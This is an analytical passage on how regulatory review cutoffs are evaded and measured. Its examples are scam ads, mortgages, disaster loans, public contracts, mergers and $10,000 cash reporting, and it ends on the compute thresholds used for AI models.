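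Singapore police gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules, according to Reuters stories reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes. The other 77%, about 112 cases, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". They included fake concert tickets, designer goods at 80% off and job ads from impostors posing as large technology companies. The police picked the examples, so the percentage doesn't describe scams in general. But it suggests a limit on what any confidence score can do, because Meta could lower its cutoff from 95% to 50% and still miss ads that its written rules allow.

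Some advertisers buy access to accounts with Meta's partner protections from specialist agencies in China. One of Meta's official partners advertised an "80% lower chance of suspension". In November 2025, a Reuters reporter tested such accounts with ads that promised a 10% weekly return. The reporter told sellers that the ads would break Meta's rules, and three agreed anyway, each for a sign-up fee of $30 or less. In the reporter's early test without a protected account, Meta had shut down flagged ads immediately. Through the protected accounts, the ads ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people.

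## How activity is moved below a cutoff, and how this is measured

The advertisers who buy protected accounts in China run the same scams as before and change only how the ads reach Meta. Other people try to avoid review by changing the size of the case, its estimated value or its description. The methods fall into five groups, by what the person changes.

| Method | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
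| Splitting | Number of cases | A bank makes one 19% cut to its risk-weighted assets in two 10% steps, each too small to need approval |
| Shrinking | Size | A home buyer borrows $400,000 instead of $402,000 and pays $2,000 more up front |
| Re-estimating | Stated value | After a refusal, a lender enters a new house value and asks again for an appraisal waiver |
| Relabelling | Category | A maker of heart-risk software calls a 24-hour warning a 30-day forecast |
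| Substitution | Activity or channel | A scam advertiser buys an account whose ads stay up until a person looks at them |

Shrinking an activity to get it under the cutoff becomes harder the further above the cutoff it starts, so people use it mainly for cases near the cutoff. Relabelling takes about as much effort for a very dangerous product as for a borderline one. Splitting also works at any distance above the cutoff, whether the activity is a large cash deposit or an AI developer's training run, and the parts can fall anywhere below it.

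### Real changes and changes on paper

A buyer who borrows $2,000 less reduces both the debt and the bank's risk. A lender can also enter a higher house value without any change in the house itself. Only this second kind of change can be deceptive, and only if the lender doesn't believe the new figure. Splitting a transaction can be either kind, depending on whether the parts really belong together.

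Researchers can tell real changes in activity from misreporting if they have a second record that the person can't edit. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, used this method on Pakistani tax returns. Pakistan's income tax rate rose in steps, and each higher rate applied to a person's whole income, so many people declared incomes just below a step. Employers also reported their staff's wages to the tax office. Workers who only underreported their income would cluster below the steps in declared income but not in the employers' figures. The comparison suggested that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was a real change in earnings.

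For loans, the second record can be the borrower's total debt. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may buy mortgages only up to a size limit, about $420,000 in 2006 and 2007, and loans above it usually carried higher interest rates. In *The Interest Rate Elasticity of Mortgage Demand*, DeFusco and Paciorek (2013) studied 2.7 million mortgages and found a sharp cluster of loans at the limit. About a third of the borrowers in the cluster had taken out a second mortgage for the rest and owed as much as they would have anyway. The others seem to have put up more cash. For each percentage point of extra interest, borrowers cut their first mortgages by 2 to 3%, but their total debt by only 1.5 to 2%.

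### The bunching estimator

In 2010, the economist Emmanuel Saez developed a way to measure such piles at tax brackets where a higher rate applies only to income above the line. Kleven and Waseem's *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013) extended the method to lines where crossing by any amount triggers the whole cost. Review thresholds are of this second type, since a loan one dollar over the cutoff needs a full appraisal.

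The method compares the number of cases near the cutoff with the number that would have been there without it. Suppose a smooth curve, drawn through loan counts well away from a $400,000 cutoff, predicts 1,000 loans in every $10,000 range:

| Loan amount | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $380,001 to $390,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| $390,001 to $400,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 | +400 |
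| $400,001 to $410,000 | 1,000 | 700 | −300 |
| $410,001 to $420,000 | 1,000 | 900 | −100 |
| $420,001 to $430,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The excess of 400 loans below the line equals the shortfall above it, which is what one would expect if 400 borrowers had trimmed their loans. To express this as a distance, divide the excess by the predicted count and multiply by the width of the range:

400 / 1,000 × $10,000 = $4,000

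Borrowers evidently differ in how much they dislike appraisals, because 100 of the missing loans in the table come from above $410,000. If all borrowers disliked appraisals equally, everyone who wanted between $400,000 and $404,000 would have cut back to $400,000, and no one who wanted more would have. The $4,000 is therefore an average of the largest cut each borrower near the line would accept to avoid the appraisal, counting those who wouldn't cut at all as zero. The 400 who did move cut their loans by about $7,500 on average, if the missing loans were spread evenly within each range.

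The estimate depends on the predicted curve, which nobody observes. Kleven and Waseem fitted a flexible curve to the data outside a window around each step, and the analyst has to choose both the window and the curve's shape. If the correct prediction for the range below the cutoff were 1,100 loans instead of 1,000, the excess would be 300 and the implied shift about $2,700. The method also assumes that nothing else changes at the same amount. If lenders also offered a discount on loans up to $400,000, the excess would reflect both the discount and the appraisal requirement.

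A third assumption is that people move below the cutoff instead of dropping out. If another 100 buyers had given up on a house because of the appraisal, the shortfall above the cutoff would be 500, and the $4,000 figure would not account for them.

#### People who don't respond

Many people don't move below a cutoff even when they would clearly gain. In Pakistan, a self-employed person whose income passed 300,000 rupees owed another 2.5 percentage points of tax on all of it, which came to about 7,500 rupees just above the cutoff. Anyone who earned up to 7,500 rupees over the cutoff would have kept more money by earning exactly 300,000. Yet 50 to 80% of the self-employed people in such ranges stayed there, as did about 90% of wage earners. People who had filed returns before were less likely to make this mistake, which suggests that many of the others didn't understand the rule.

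A small pile can therefore mean that people don't mind the review or that they haven't heard of the cutoff. If half the borrowers in the loan example didn't know about the cutoff, the average for those who did would be $8,000, twice the first estimate. The pile at a new cutoff will probably grow as more people learn about it.

#### Round numbers

Regulators and borrowers both favor round numbers, so some of the clustering at $400,000 would exist without any rule. If round-number loans alone would have raised the count below the cutoff to 1,250, the cutoff accounts for only 150 of the extra loans, and the implied shift falls from $4,000 to $1,500.

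From 2001, American firms had to notify the government of mergers above $50 million. Wollmann (2018), in the *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”*, counted 293 mergers at exactly $50 million, compared with 7 between $49.85 million and $49.95 million and 9 between $50.05 million and $50.15 million. There were also 200 at exactly $45 million and 142 at $55 million, though neither amount was a cutoff. Some of the 293 may have been priced to avoid notification, but $50 million is a rounder number than the other two, so the counts don't show how many.

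One way to separate deliberate avoidance of a cutoff from a habit of using round numbers is to compare the cutoff with equally round numbers that have no legal significance. Almost 60% of self-employed Pakistanis declared their income in whole thousands. Kleven and Waseem used the clusters at figures such as 250,000 rupees, where the tax rate didn't change, to estimate how much of the clustering where the rate did change was habit. A better method, when possible, is to watch what happens after a cutoff moves, as the appraisal cutoff did in 2019.

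### Disaster loans

The best measurement of this kind comes from a US federal programme that lends to households after floods, storms and fires. Homeowners who borrow more than a set amount must pledge the house as collateral, and no other term of the loan changes at that point. Like a mandatory review, the pledge is a burden that arrives all at once when the borrower crosses the cutoff. The cutoff was $10,000 from 2005 to 2007, $14,000 from 2008 to 2013 and $25,000 from 2014 to 2018.

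Collier, Ellis and Keys (2025), in *The Cost of Consumer Collateral*, found that the median borrower would give up 40% of the loan to avoid pledging collateral. For example, someone who needed about $41,700 would settle for the $25,000 cutoff. Among borrowers with losses above the cutoff, 38% borrowed exactly that amount.

The study's strength is that the programme's own inspectors measure the damage. Homeowners can choose how much to borrow but not how much damage the flood did, and the damage figures don't bunch below the cutoff, so Collier and colleagues could compare households with the same damage under different cutoffs. The average household with $16,000 of damage borrowed about $3,000 less when the cutoff was $10,000 than when it was $25,000. Two other methods, including the standard curve, gave similar results, and all the estimates of the median fell between 37% and 48%.

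About 10% of borrowers asked for exactly the cutoff amount when they first applied, but about a third ended up borrowing that amount. In between, they met a loan officer and could change the amount at no cost until the money arrived. The leaflet that came with the application already mentioned the collateral rule, so the requirement probably became more vivid when borrowers had to act on it. If that also happens with appraisals, a loan officer who mentions the fee could cause more avoidance than the published rule does.

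Financial cost doesn't fully explain why borrowers cluster at the cutoff. Among those who owed more on their mortgages than their homes were worth, and so had no equity to lose, around 30% still stayed at the cutoff. The implied shift therefore measures how much people dislike a requirement, which can be more than it costs them.

A smaller cluster appeared at $50,000 in the later years. Above that amount, borrowers had to get a building permit, document the project's cost and financing, and prove the work with receipts or an inspection. Collier and colleagues think these checks explain the cluster, which would make it a direct case of people avoiding a review, but borrowers may also have chosen $50,000 because it is a round number.

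Pledging collateral, which some borrowers avoided by staying below the cutoff, reduced defaults by 36%, about as much as a credit score 100 points higher. A simple comparison of loans with and without collateral showed a reduction of only 13%, because the borrowers who stayed below the cutoff were better credit risks to begin with. Regulators who compare cases just above and just below a cutoff will make the same error whenever people can choose which side they fall on.

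### Public contracts

Governments usually require open competition for large contracts and let officials choose among invited firms for small ones. Which rule applies normally depends on the contract's expected value, and the official who wants the discretion often writes that estimate. The official can then easily lower the estimate without changing the purchase.

A reform in the Czech Republic let officials invite as few as five firms to bid, instead of holding an open auction, if a contract's expected value was below a new cutoff. For construction, the cutoff was 20 million koruna, about $1 million. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, compared contract values before and after the reform and found new clusters just below the cutoffs for construction and services, with a smaller one for goods. An earlier version in Palguta (2016), a doctoral thesis, explains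 that expected values are less transparent for construction and services. The cost of a drainage project, for example, is harder to check than the price of a van. Comparing the two periods also gave lower estimates of manipulation than a smooth curve would have, because officials had already been rounding their figures before the reform.

The manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to firms that can hide their owners. Just below the cutoffs, these firms also received higher prices, relative to the official estimate, than firms with traceable owners. This doesn't prove corruption, but an honest official who wanted to hire a reliable local builder would have no special reason to prefer firms that can hide their owners.

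In Italy, the same behaviour had better results. Decio Coviello and three co-authors examined public works contracts from about 10,000 administrations between 2000 and 2005 in a 2022 study, which they summarise on VoxEU. Contracts piled up below cutoffs of €200,000 and €300,000 at bodies run by appointed officials, such as ministries and the road authority, but not at municipalities and provinces, whose leaders are elected. Manipulated contracts finished sooner, with shorter delays and smaller cost overruns, and went to firms at less risk of financial failure. They also went repeatedly to the same firms. When a 2006 reform moved the cutoffs, manipulation fell and results got worse, particularly at the bodies with appointed officials.

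The Italian results don't show that the officials were honest. According to the study, the findings are consistent with some officials taking bribes and still choosing competent firms, and the public may have paid higher prices for the better work. But the results show that a cluster of cases below a cutoff is weak evidence of harm. In the V* formula, the gain from a review depends on r, the share of bad cases that it catches. If an open auction attracts low bidders who finish late, r can be close to zero, and avoiding the auction does the public little harm. The Czech and Italian studies differ in country, period and measure of quality, so neither refutes the other.

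### Mergers

American firms that plan a large merger must notify the government and wait while antitrust officials review it. In 2001, Congress raised the size threshold for this requirement from about $15 million to $50 million. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used the change to study how firms respond when review is removed. He compared newly exempt mergers with larger ones that always required notice. He also compared mergers between competitors with mergers between firms in different industries.

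Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply, by about 324 a year. Nothing similar happened among the larger deals. Wollmann concluded that the review had mostly worked by discouraging firms from proposing mergers that it would have blocked. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) estimates that the change concentrated more than $50 billion of output over ten years.

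This evidence doesn't depend on deals bunching just below the cutoff. A firm that buys a $30 million competitor because nobody will review the deal hasn't shrunk the deal to avoid review, and the price is well below the cutoff.

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the number of mergers rose but objects that the data can't show harm. Wollmann's study counted firms as competitors if they shared a four-digit industry code, which is far too broad. In 52 of 80 cartel indictments from the 1970s, the four-digit industry was at least 100 times the size of the affected market. Some of the extra mergers may also have been harmless deals that firms had avoided because of the cost and delay of review. Wollmann says his results can't settle which cutoff is best. The objection is right about harm, but it doesn't explain away the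 response to the cutoff. If the codes had been meaningless, mergers within them would not have increased relative to other mergers only after 2001 and only among exempt deals.

#### How deal values fall below the line

Since 2005 the cutoff for notification has changed with the economy every year, which helps researchers distinguish deals priced to avoid notification from deals that simply have round prices. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) examines American mergers from 2001 to 2019 and finds about 40% more deals than expected just below the cutoff. This excess moved with the cutoff each year. It did not appear at the following year's cutoff or among hotel and real estate deals, which never require notification.

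The contracts suggest how the parties did it. Buyers paid less than usual for the company but were more likely to employ its chief executive afterwards, extend its directors' insurance and accept more of the losses if the seller's promises proved untrue. More of the deals also included an earnout, a later payment that depends on results, whose value the buyer has to estimate. A buyer and seller who agree that a company is worth $95 million can record $88 million and make up much of the difference through these terms. The lower price is real, but it is only the part of the payment that counts towards the cutoff. The law forbids manipulating a deal's value to avoid notification, but each of these terms is also common in honest deals.

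Rival firms' share prices rose when competitors merged in this way. This suggests weaker competition, since rivals should lose from a merger that only makes the merged firm more efficient. In retail, the prices of products that the rivals sold in common also jumped.

#### Would a review have caught anything?

Wollmann's later paper, *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers part of Stapp's objection by studying a single industry. It examines about 4,000 changes of ownership at American dialysis clinics between 1996 and 2017, of which only around half were large enough to require notice. Patients need treatment several times a week and go to a nearby clinic, so clinics compete locally. A town may have just two, each worth $3 million to $5 million. If one buys the other, the town has a monopoly, but the deal is far too small to require notice.

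The government made the buyer give up the dialysis clinic in close to 90% of the reported purchases that would have concentrated a local market the most, but in almost none of the equally harmful purchases below the cutoff. After exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by two percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalisation rate rose by four points from 64%. Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger would have brought $2.1 billion in benefits for $10 million in government costs.

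The estimate comes from a model. It leaves out the firms' own costs, but those are unlikely to change the result. Even if each of the roughly 2,000 exempt purchases had needed a filing that cost $100,000, the total would have been $200 million, about a tenth of the benefit. Dialysis is probably an extreme case, because Medicare sets most of the prices, so clinics compete on quality, and poorer quality can kill patients. The study is strong evidence that deal size is a bad trigger for review where markets are local, because the loss from a bad merger there depends on how many competitors remain, not on the clinic's price.

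### Gaming that leaves no pile

A lack of bunching below a cutoff can mean that nobody is able to adjust the number. In *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2024) studied purchases of publicly traded companies, where the market price makes a false value hard to sustain. They found no bunching below the notification cutoff. But the merged firms and their competitors cut research, patenting and investment more after deals just below the cutoff than after deals just above it, even among deals within $10 million of it. Because no one had moved deals below the cutoff, this comparison avoids the error that affected the simple comparison for disaster loans. The exemption from notification seems to have done harm here without any gaming.

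Firms can also avoid publishing a deal's value. Wollmann, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, found that 60% of some 123,000 American mergers between 1994 and 2011 had no published value. Researchers had usually left these out, assuming they were trivial. After the cutoff rose in 2001, the number of mergers without published values grew by nearly 50% relative to those with them. Firms have a reason to say little about an exempt merger, since officials can still challenge it if they read about it.

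Researchers can work out some of the missing values, because listed companies must report the total cash they spend on acquisitions each year. If a company spent $60 million on two deals and announced one at $25 million, the other cost $35 million. Most of the deals with missing values turned out to be worth between $10 million and $100 million, so many would have required notice under the original law. Counting them raised the estimated output involved in exempt mergers between competitors from $273 billion to $658 billion, so a study using only published values would have missed more than half of it.

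A purchase can fall below a cutoff because of how its value is calculated, even if the buyer adjusts nothing. Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024), in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital*, point out that merger review can depend on the book value of the assets a firm buys, and accounting standards keep most intangible assets, such as software and know-how that a company developed itself, off the books. As a result, thousands of purchases of firms rich in such assets have gone unreported.

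An official with enough authority can raise the cutoff instead of changing the case. IACRC's *Red Flag*, a guide for corruption investigators, gives the example of project officials who raise the limit for contracts without competition from $50,000 to $100,000. An $80,000 contract can then avoid competition without any change to its price. An investigator who looked for a cluster of contracts just below $50,000 would find none, and would do better to ask who changed the limit and which contracts followed. JPMorgan's managers did something similar when they temporarily raised the bank's risk limit.

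The bunching estimator suits home lending best of the four fields because every loan has an exact amount on record. It can't be applied to the definition of a medical device, and only insiders have the data to apply it to platforms' confidence scores or banks' model ratings. If a bank puts models with seven or more points in its top tier, an auditor who finds many models at six points and few at seven could have someone independent rescore the six-point models.

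## Rules that make cutoffs harder to evade

Studies of bunching detect avoidance after it has happened, but regulators can also make avoidance harder or less rewarding. American law goes furthest with cash, making it a crime to split a transaction to stay below a cutoff. The government has enforced that law against shopkeepers as well as money launderers.

### The $10,000 cash report

American banks, casinos and money transfer businesses must file a report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. This is a cutoff for reporting rather than for review, since no official has to check the transaction before it goes through, but people have the same reasons to stay below it. The bank counts the money, so a customer can't understate the amount, and the obvious method left is to split it into smaller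 transactions.

The Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold in 1972 and added an aggregation rule in 1987, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). A bank must add up all the cash it knows was paid in by or for one person during a business day, and separately add up the cash taken out. If a shop's owner deposits $6,000 in the morning and an employee deposits $5,000 of the shop's takings at a different branch in the afternoon, the bank has to report $11,000.

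The rule adds up cash only within one bank and one day. A customer who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday stays below the cutoff, and so does one who deposits $9,000 at each of two banks. A weekly total would catch the first customer, but it would also catch a café that deposits $2,500 in cash on each of five days.

In 1986, Congress made it a crime to split cash transactions across any number of days or banks to evade the reporting requirement. This offence, called structuring, depends on motive, so although software can add up the deposits, someone has to find out why the customer made them.

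### What a structurer has to know

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) concerned a gambler, Waldemar Ratzlaf, who ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a Reno casino. On learning that banks report large cash transactions, he bought cashier's cheques, each for less than $10,000 and from a different bank, and used them to pay the casino. The trial judge told the jury that the government had to prove Ratzlaf knew about the banks' duty to report and tried to evade it, but not that he knew splitting the money was illegal. The jury convicted him.

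Until 1993, appeals courts had consistently taken the trial judge's view, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*. In January 1994 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The statute punished only people who broke it "willfully", which the majority took to mean knowing that their conduct was unlawful. The majority reasoned that splitting cash isn't obviously wicked, since a person might do it to avoid a tax audit or to hide wealth from a former spouse.

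Congress undid the ruling eight months later with the Money Laundering Suppression Act of 1994, which gave structuring its own penalty and left out the word "willfully". Prosecutors must still prove that the person knew about the reporting requirement and meant to evade it, but not knowing that structuring is illegal is no longer a defence.

The change made the law much easier to enforce, but also much easier to break by accident. Someone with lawful money and no unpaid tax still commits a crime by splitting a deposit to avoid a form. Bank staff told GAO that some customers cancel a large transaction or break it into smaller ones when asked for personal details, so the request itself can prompt the offence.

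### Seizures from lawful businesses

The government could also take the money without convicting anyone. In civil forfeiture, it brings a case against the property, and the owner must go to court to get it back. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized nearly $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa. Hinders said she had kept deposits small because her mother had told her it saved the bank paperwork. The government never charged her with a crime and dropped the case in 2014. That year the IRS said it would generally stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone.

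In March 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported on a sample of 278 investigations in which structuring was the main ground for seizure. In about nine out of ten, the money appeared to have come from lawful businesses. The inspector general also found that prosecutors had encouraged quick seizures that they could settle by negotiation over slower cases about drugs or laundering. The sample leaves out launderers whom agents pursued on other grounds, so the figure doesn't mean that nine in ten structurers are honest. But it suggests that when agents can seize money on the pattern of deposits alone, they often take it from lawful businesses, whose bank records are easier to find than a drug dealer's.

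The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 allows the IRS to seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner split it to hide another crime. The owner can also get a prompt court hearing. The act did not change the offence itself, and its limit on seizures applies only to the IRS.

Lawmakers could have chosen a milder sanction from the start. When an accounting error below 5% is deliberate, for instance, SEC staff treat the intent as evidence that the error matters. The equivalent for cash is to report the customer anyway, which banks already do. They must file a suspicious activity report, with a written account, on anyone who seems to be structuring, and they filed more than 500,000 of these in 2023. A customer who splits a deposit to avoid one report may therefore trigger a more damaging one. Nicholas Anthony, a critic of the system, told a House hearing that staying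 under $10,000 is among the most common reasons for suspicious activity reports, while terrorism accounts for 0.013% of them (Anthony (2026)).

### A figure from 1972

Regulators index the appraisal exemption for small higher-priced mortgages to inflation, but nobody indexed the $10,000 cutoff. If it had risen with consumer prices, it would have reached about $72,880 by 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014. They filed 12.9 million in 2002 and, according to the House Financial Services Committee (2026), about 21.5 million in 2025.

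GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023. FinCEN's estimates imply that a report costs $3.40 to file, although some banks put it at $10 to $81. At that rate of use, the filing cost per opened report is between $63 and $1,500. A $20,000 cutoff would have reduced filings by 65% in 2023.

Investigators mostly want to keep the current cutoff. An estimated 76% of law enforcement agencies told GAO that a higher one would hurt their work. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), roughly 70% of the investigations that rested solely on a cash report had a main subject with at least one aggregated report below $20,000. This is limited evidence against raising the cutoff to $20,000, because cash reports set off only about 1% of the IRS's criminal investigations. Suspicious activity reports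 set off about ten times as many, and banks would still file them whatever the cutoff for cash reports.

A higher cutoff would also change who has a reason to split deposits. If it were $30,000, a shopkeeper with $18,000 could deposit it all at once. A launderer could split $300,000 more easily, into ten deposits of $30,000 instead of the 30 deposits of $10,000 needed today.

The House's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* and the Senate's STREAMLINE Act, described in Sen. Kennedy's *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape* (2025), would make that change, raising the cutoff to $30,000 and updating it every five years. In July 2026 supporters tried to attach the increase to the annual defence bill, according to America's Credit Unions' *Supporting CTR/SAR modernizations, MBL relief in House NDAA*. FinCEN left the cutoff out of its proposed rule this year, but its director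 said senior Treasury officials were discussing it (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher cutoffs that take account of how long a bank has known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). As of early December, the cutoff still appears to be $10,000.

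### Alternatives to a criminal penalty

Regulators have other ways to protect a cutoff, and each works against some methods of avoidance better than others.

| Counter-measure | Avoidance it weakens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation across related parties | Splitting | Tracking who is related to whom |
| Random review below the cutoff | Splitting, false values, false labels | Reviews of honest cases |
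| Graduated duties | Shrinking | Rules that are harder to learn |
| Measurement by an outsider | Re-estimating, relabelling | Paying someone independent |
| Power to designate a case | Shrinking, relabelling, substitution | Less certainty for firms |
| Unannounced cutoff | Shrinking, re-estimating | Less notice of what the law requires |

### Adding up related parties

An aggregation rule has to define which cases belong together. A rule that counted all the debt on a house, for example, would have caught the borrowers who stayed within Fannie Mae's size limit by taking out a second mortgage. The EU's merger regulation treats purchases between the same buyer and seller within two years as a single deal.

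The cash rule shows how serious the drawbacks of aggregation can be. A bank can't know at the first deposit whether the same person will make another, so some banks record who brings in cash from $500 upwards, while others record nobody below $10,000. One large bank told GAO that some of its aggregated totals involved more than 750 parties. Investigators said such reports can lump unrelated transactions together and make the money harder to trace. Aggregating by owner is usually worthwhile despite these drawbacks, because the owner benefits from splitting transactions. The case for aggregating by whoever carried the cash to the bank is weaker, and two banks suggested dropping that requirement.

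Regulators must also decide whether motive matters. The EU's 2014 directive on public contracts forbids officials to divide a purchase if doing so would take it outside the directive's rules, unless they have objective reasons for dividing it. The officials, who know their reasons, must therefore explain them. This approach suits a ministry with a procurement department much better than a café owner depositing cash at a bank.

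### Random review below the line

Suppose that avoiding review saves $600 and getting caught costs $20,000. If the regulator reviews a random share of the cases below the cutoff, the avoider's average loss is that share multiplied by $20,000. Avoidance stops paying when

review rate × $20,000 > $600

which means a rate above 3%. If avoiders can't escape notice, checking about one case in 33 is enough to remove the gain.

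The 3% figure assumes that every review detects the avoidance, that avoiders know the rate and go by the average result, and that they actually pay the $20,000. Detection is the weakest of these assumptions. An appraiser who visits a house can see that the lender's value is too high, but may have no way to tell that a second loan on the house belongs to the same deal. The required rate rises in proportion as detection falls:

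| Reviews that detect the avoidance | Review rate needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 25% | 12% |
| 10% | 30% |

Random review works especially well against splitting because each part can be selected. Someone who splits a transaction into ten parts faces a 26% chance that a 3% review will select at least one of them. If a reviewer could recognise the whole scheme from any one part, a rate of about 0.3% would be enough to catch the split transaction as often as a 3% rate catches an undivided one.

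Random review below the cutoff does little to deter people from shrinking a transaction to fit under it, which is normally lawful. A buyer who borrows $400,000 instead of $402,000 to avoid a $600 appraisal has done nothing that deserves a $20,000 penalty, so the most the buyer risks is having to get the appraisal anyway. A 3% review rate lowers the average saving only from $600 to $582.

Appraising 3% of the 214,000 loans that regulators exempted in 2019 would take about 6,400 appraisals and cost $3.9 million at $600 each, compared with $128 million for appraising all of them. Regulators would also learn how many bad loans lie below the cutoff and how many of those an appraiser would catch, which they did not know when they raised the cutoff.

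Large penalties can deter evasion even when few cases are reviewed, but they also do more harm to people who are wrongly accused. If 200,000 honest borrowers face a 3% review rate and reviewers wrongly accuse 1% of those they check, 60 people owe $20,000 each. Given the structuring seizures, a regulator would do better to review more cases and charge smaller penalties. A $5,000 penalty with a 12% review rate removes the same $600 gain from evasion as a $20,000 penalty with a 3% rate.

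### Several small steps

With a single cutoff at $400,000, a borrower can save $600 by taking a slightly smaller loan. If regulators replaced it with four cutoffs, each adding $150 in cost and requiring a somewhat fuller inspection than the last, the borrower would have about a quarter of the incentive to borrow less at any one of them. If each further dollar cut from a loan bothers borrowers as much as the one before, about as many people would reduce their loans as under the single cutoff, but each would do so by about a quarter as much.

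A lottery could smooth the cutoff further. A rule could require appraisals for a random share of loans, rising from none at $300,000 to all at $500,000. Each extra $1,000 borrowed would then raise the chance of a $600 appraisal by half a percentage point, so borrowing $2,000 less would save only $6 on average.

Simplicity is valuable, however. A fixed cutoff is easy to check, whereas an examiner would have to audit a lottery to make sure the bank didn't keep redrawing until it liked the result. Ordinary people already misunderstand simple cutoffs, as most wage earners just above Pakistan's tax steps seem to have done. Graduated duties therefore suit institutions that meet the same costly rule every year and have staff to follow it. A bank near the $10 billion cutoff also has far more reason to distort its business than a home buyer has to distort a loan.

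The House moved towards graduated rules for banks in July 2026, when it passed a package that includes the TAILOR Act. The act would require regulators to fit future financial rules to an institution's size, complexity and risk, according to Rep. Barry Loudermilk's *‘Main Street Capital Access Act’ Passes House with Two Rep. Loudermilk-Sponsored Provisions* (2026). That requirement doesn't set a number of tiers, so a regulator could meet it with one large exemption that has a sharp cutoff. For cash reports, America's Credit Unions (2025) has proposed a risk-based cutoff as an alternative to raising and indexing the existing one.

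### Who measures, and who can override the number

Sometimes the number that a cutoff applies to can come from someone other than the regulated party. For disaster loans, government inspectors measured the damage. If the collateral rule had depended on their figures instead of the loan amount, borrowers could not have avoided it by borrowing less.

An outside measurer also has to be independent. Appraisers often just confirm the contract price, partly because lenders decide who gets the next job. Assigning appraisers at random and paying them from a common fund would weaken that pressure but require some administration. Bessent's idea of using the length of a customer relationship would also make manipulation harder, because nobody can give a new account ten years of history, although a launderer could buy an old business with a long-standing account.

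A regulator may also keep the power to apply its rules to cases below the cutoff. The OCC can require an appraisal for a small loan on safety grounds, the US health secretary can bring exempt medical software back under regulation, and the EU can designate AI models below its compute cutoff for stricter regulation. These powers are most useful where the number used for the cutoff is a poor guide to harm, as with mergers of dialysis clinics.

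FinCEN uses this approach on whole districts. It now requires certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 (Blankenship, 2026, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*). Moving $9,000 unreported through one of them takes at least ten transactions instead of one. But a customer can drive to a business outside the area, and the businesses inside it must report everyone who cashes a $1,200 pay cheque. In 2025, FinCEN raised the cutoff from $200 in an earlier border order to $1,000 (PolicyRisk, *Border Bucks Beware*).

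Designation has two weaknesses. First, a firm below the published number can't be sure it is exempt, and officials could use the power against firms they dislike. They should therefore have to give reasons that a court can review. Second, officials can designate only what they know about. American antitrust officials may challenge a merger of any size but seldom hear of the small ones. Requiring a short notice for exempt cases, like the yearly list of minor model changes that European banks send their supervisors, would make the power more useful.

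### Keeping the cutoff secret

If borrowers knew only that the cutoff lay somewhere between $350,000 and $450,000, with every figure equally likely, cutting a loan from $402,000 to $400,000 would lower the chance of an appraisal by two percentage points and save $12 on average. Few borrowers would bother, and they would have no known cutoff to bunch below.

Keeping a cutoff secret doesn't work if people can easily find it by testing. Lenders can do so by resubmitting house values to appraisal waiver software, and insiders can leak the cutoff. A regulator would have to limit resubmissions or change the cutoff often.

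The stronger objection is that people should be able to find out what the law requires before it penalises them. In American law, an agency generally can't enforce a rule that it should have published and didn't, unless the person actually knew of it. The majority in *Ratzlaf* worried about punishing people for breaking a published law they had never heard of, and a secret cutoff would put everyone in that position.

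The objection is much weaker when officials use the cutoff only to choose whom to check. The IRS keeps secret the formula that helps it choose tax returns for audit, but taxpayers still have notice of their duties, because they owe the same tax whether or not they are audited. A bank, by contrast, has to know before it lends whether it must hire an appraiser. Secrecy is therefore defensible for choosing which exempt loans to inspect, but hard to defend for the appraisal requirement itself. A secret selection rule can still favour some groups unfairly, so an agency could publish each year's cutoff after the year ends and draw a new one for the next.

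## AI developers: compute and revenue thresholds

Lawmakers have published their cutoffs for advanced AI because developers need to know their duties before they spend months training a model, whereas tax officials can keep an audit formula secret. Most of these cutoffs are set in terms of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and a typical cutoff is 10^25 FLOPs.

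Crossing a cutoff requires the developer to test the model, report on it and answer officials' questions, but it doesn't require anyone to review the model's individual answers. Separate rules govern AI that decides individual cases, such as job applications.

### Why lawmakers count operations

A developer knows a model's training compute early, because the total depends on chips it has to book in advance:

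chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A developer that rents 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days. It can make this estimate before training starts. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), EU lawmakers gave such early knowledge as a reason for requiring prompt notice. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends.

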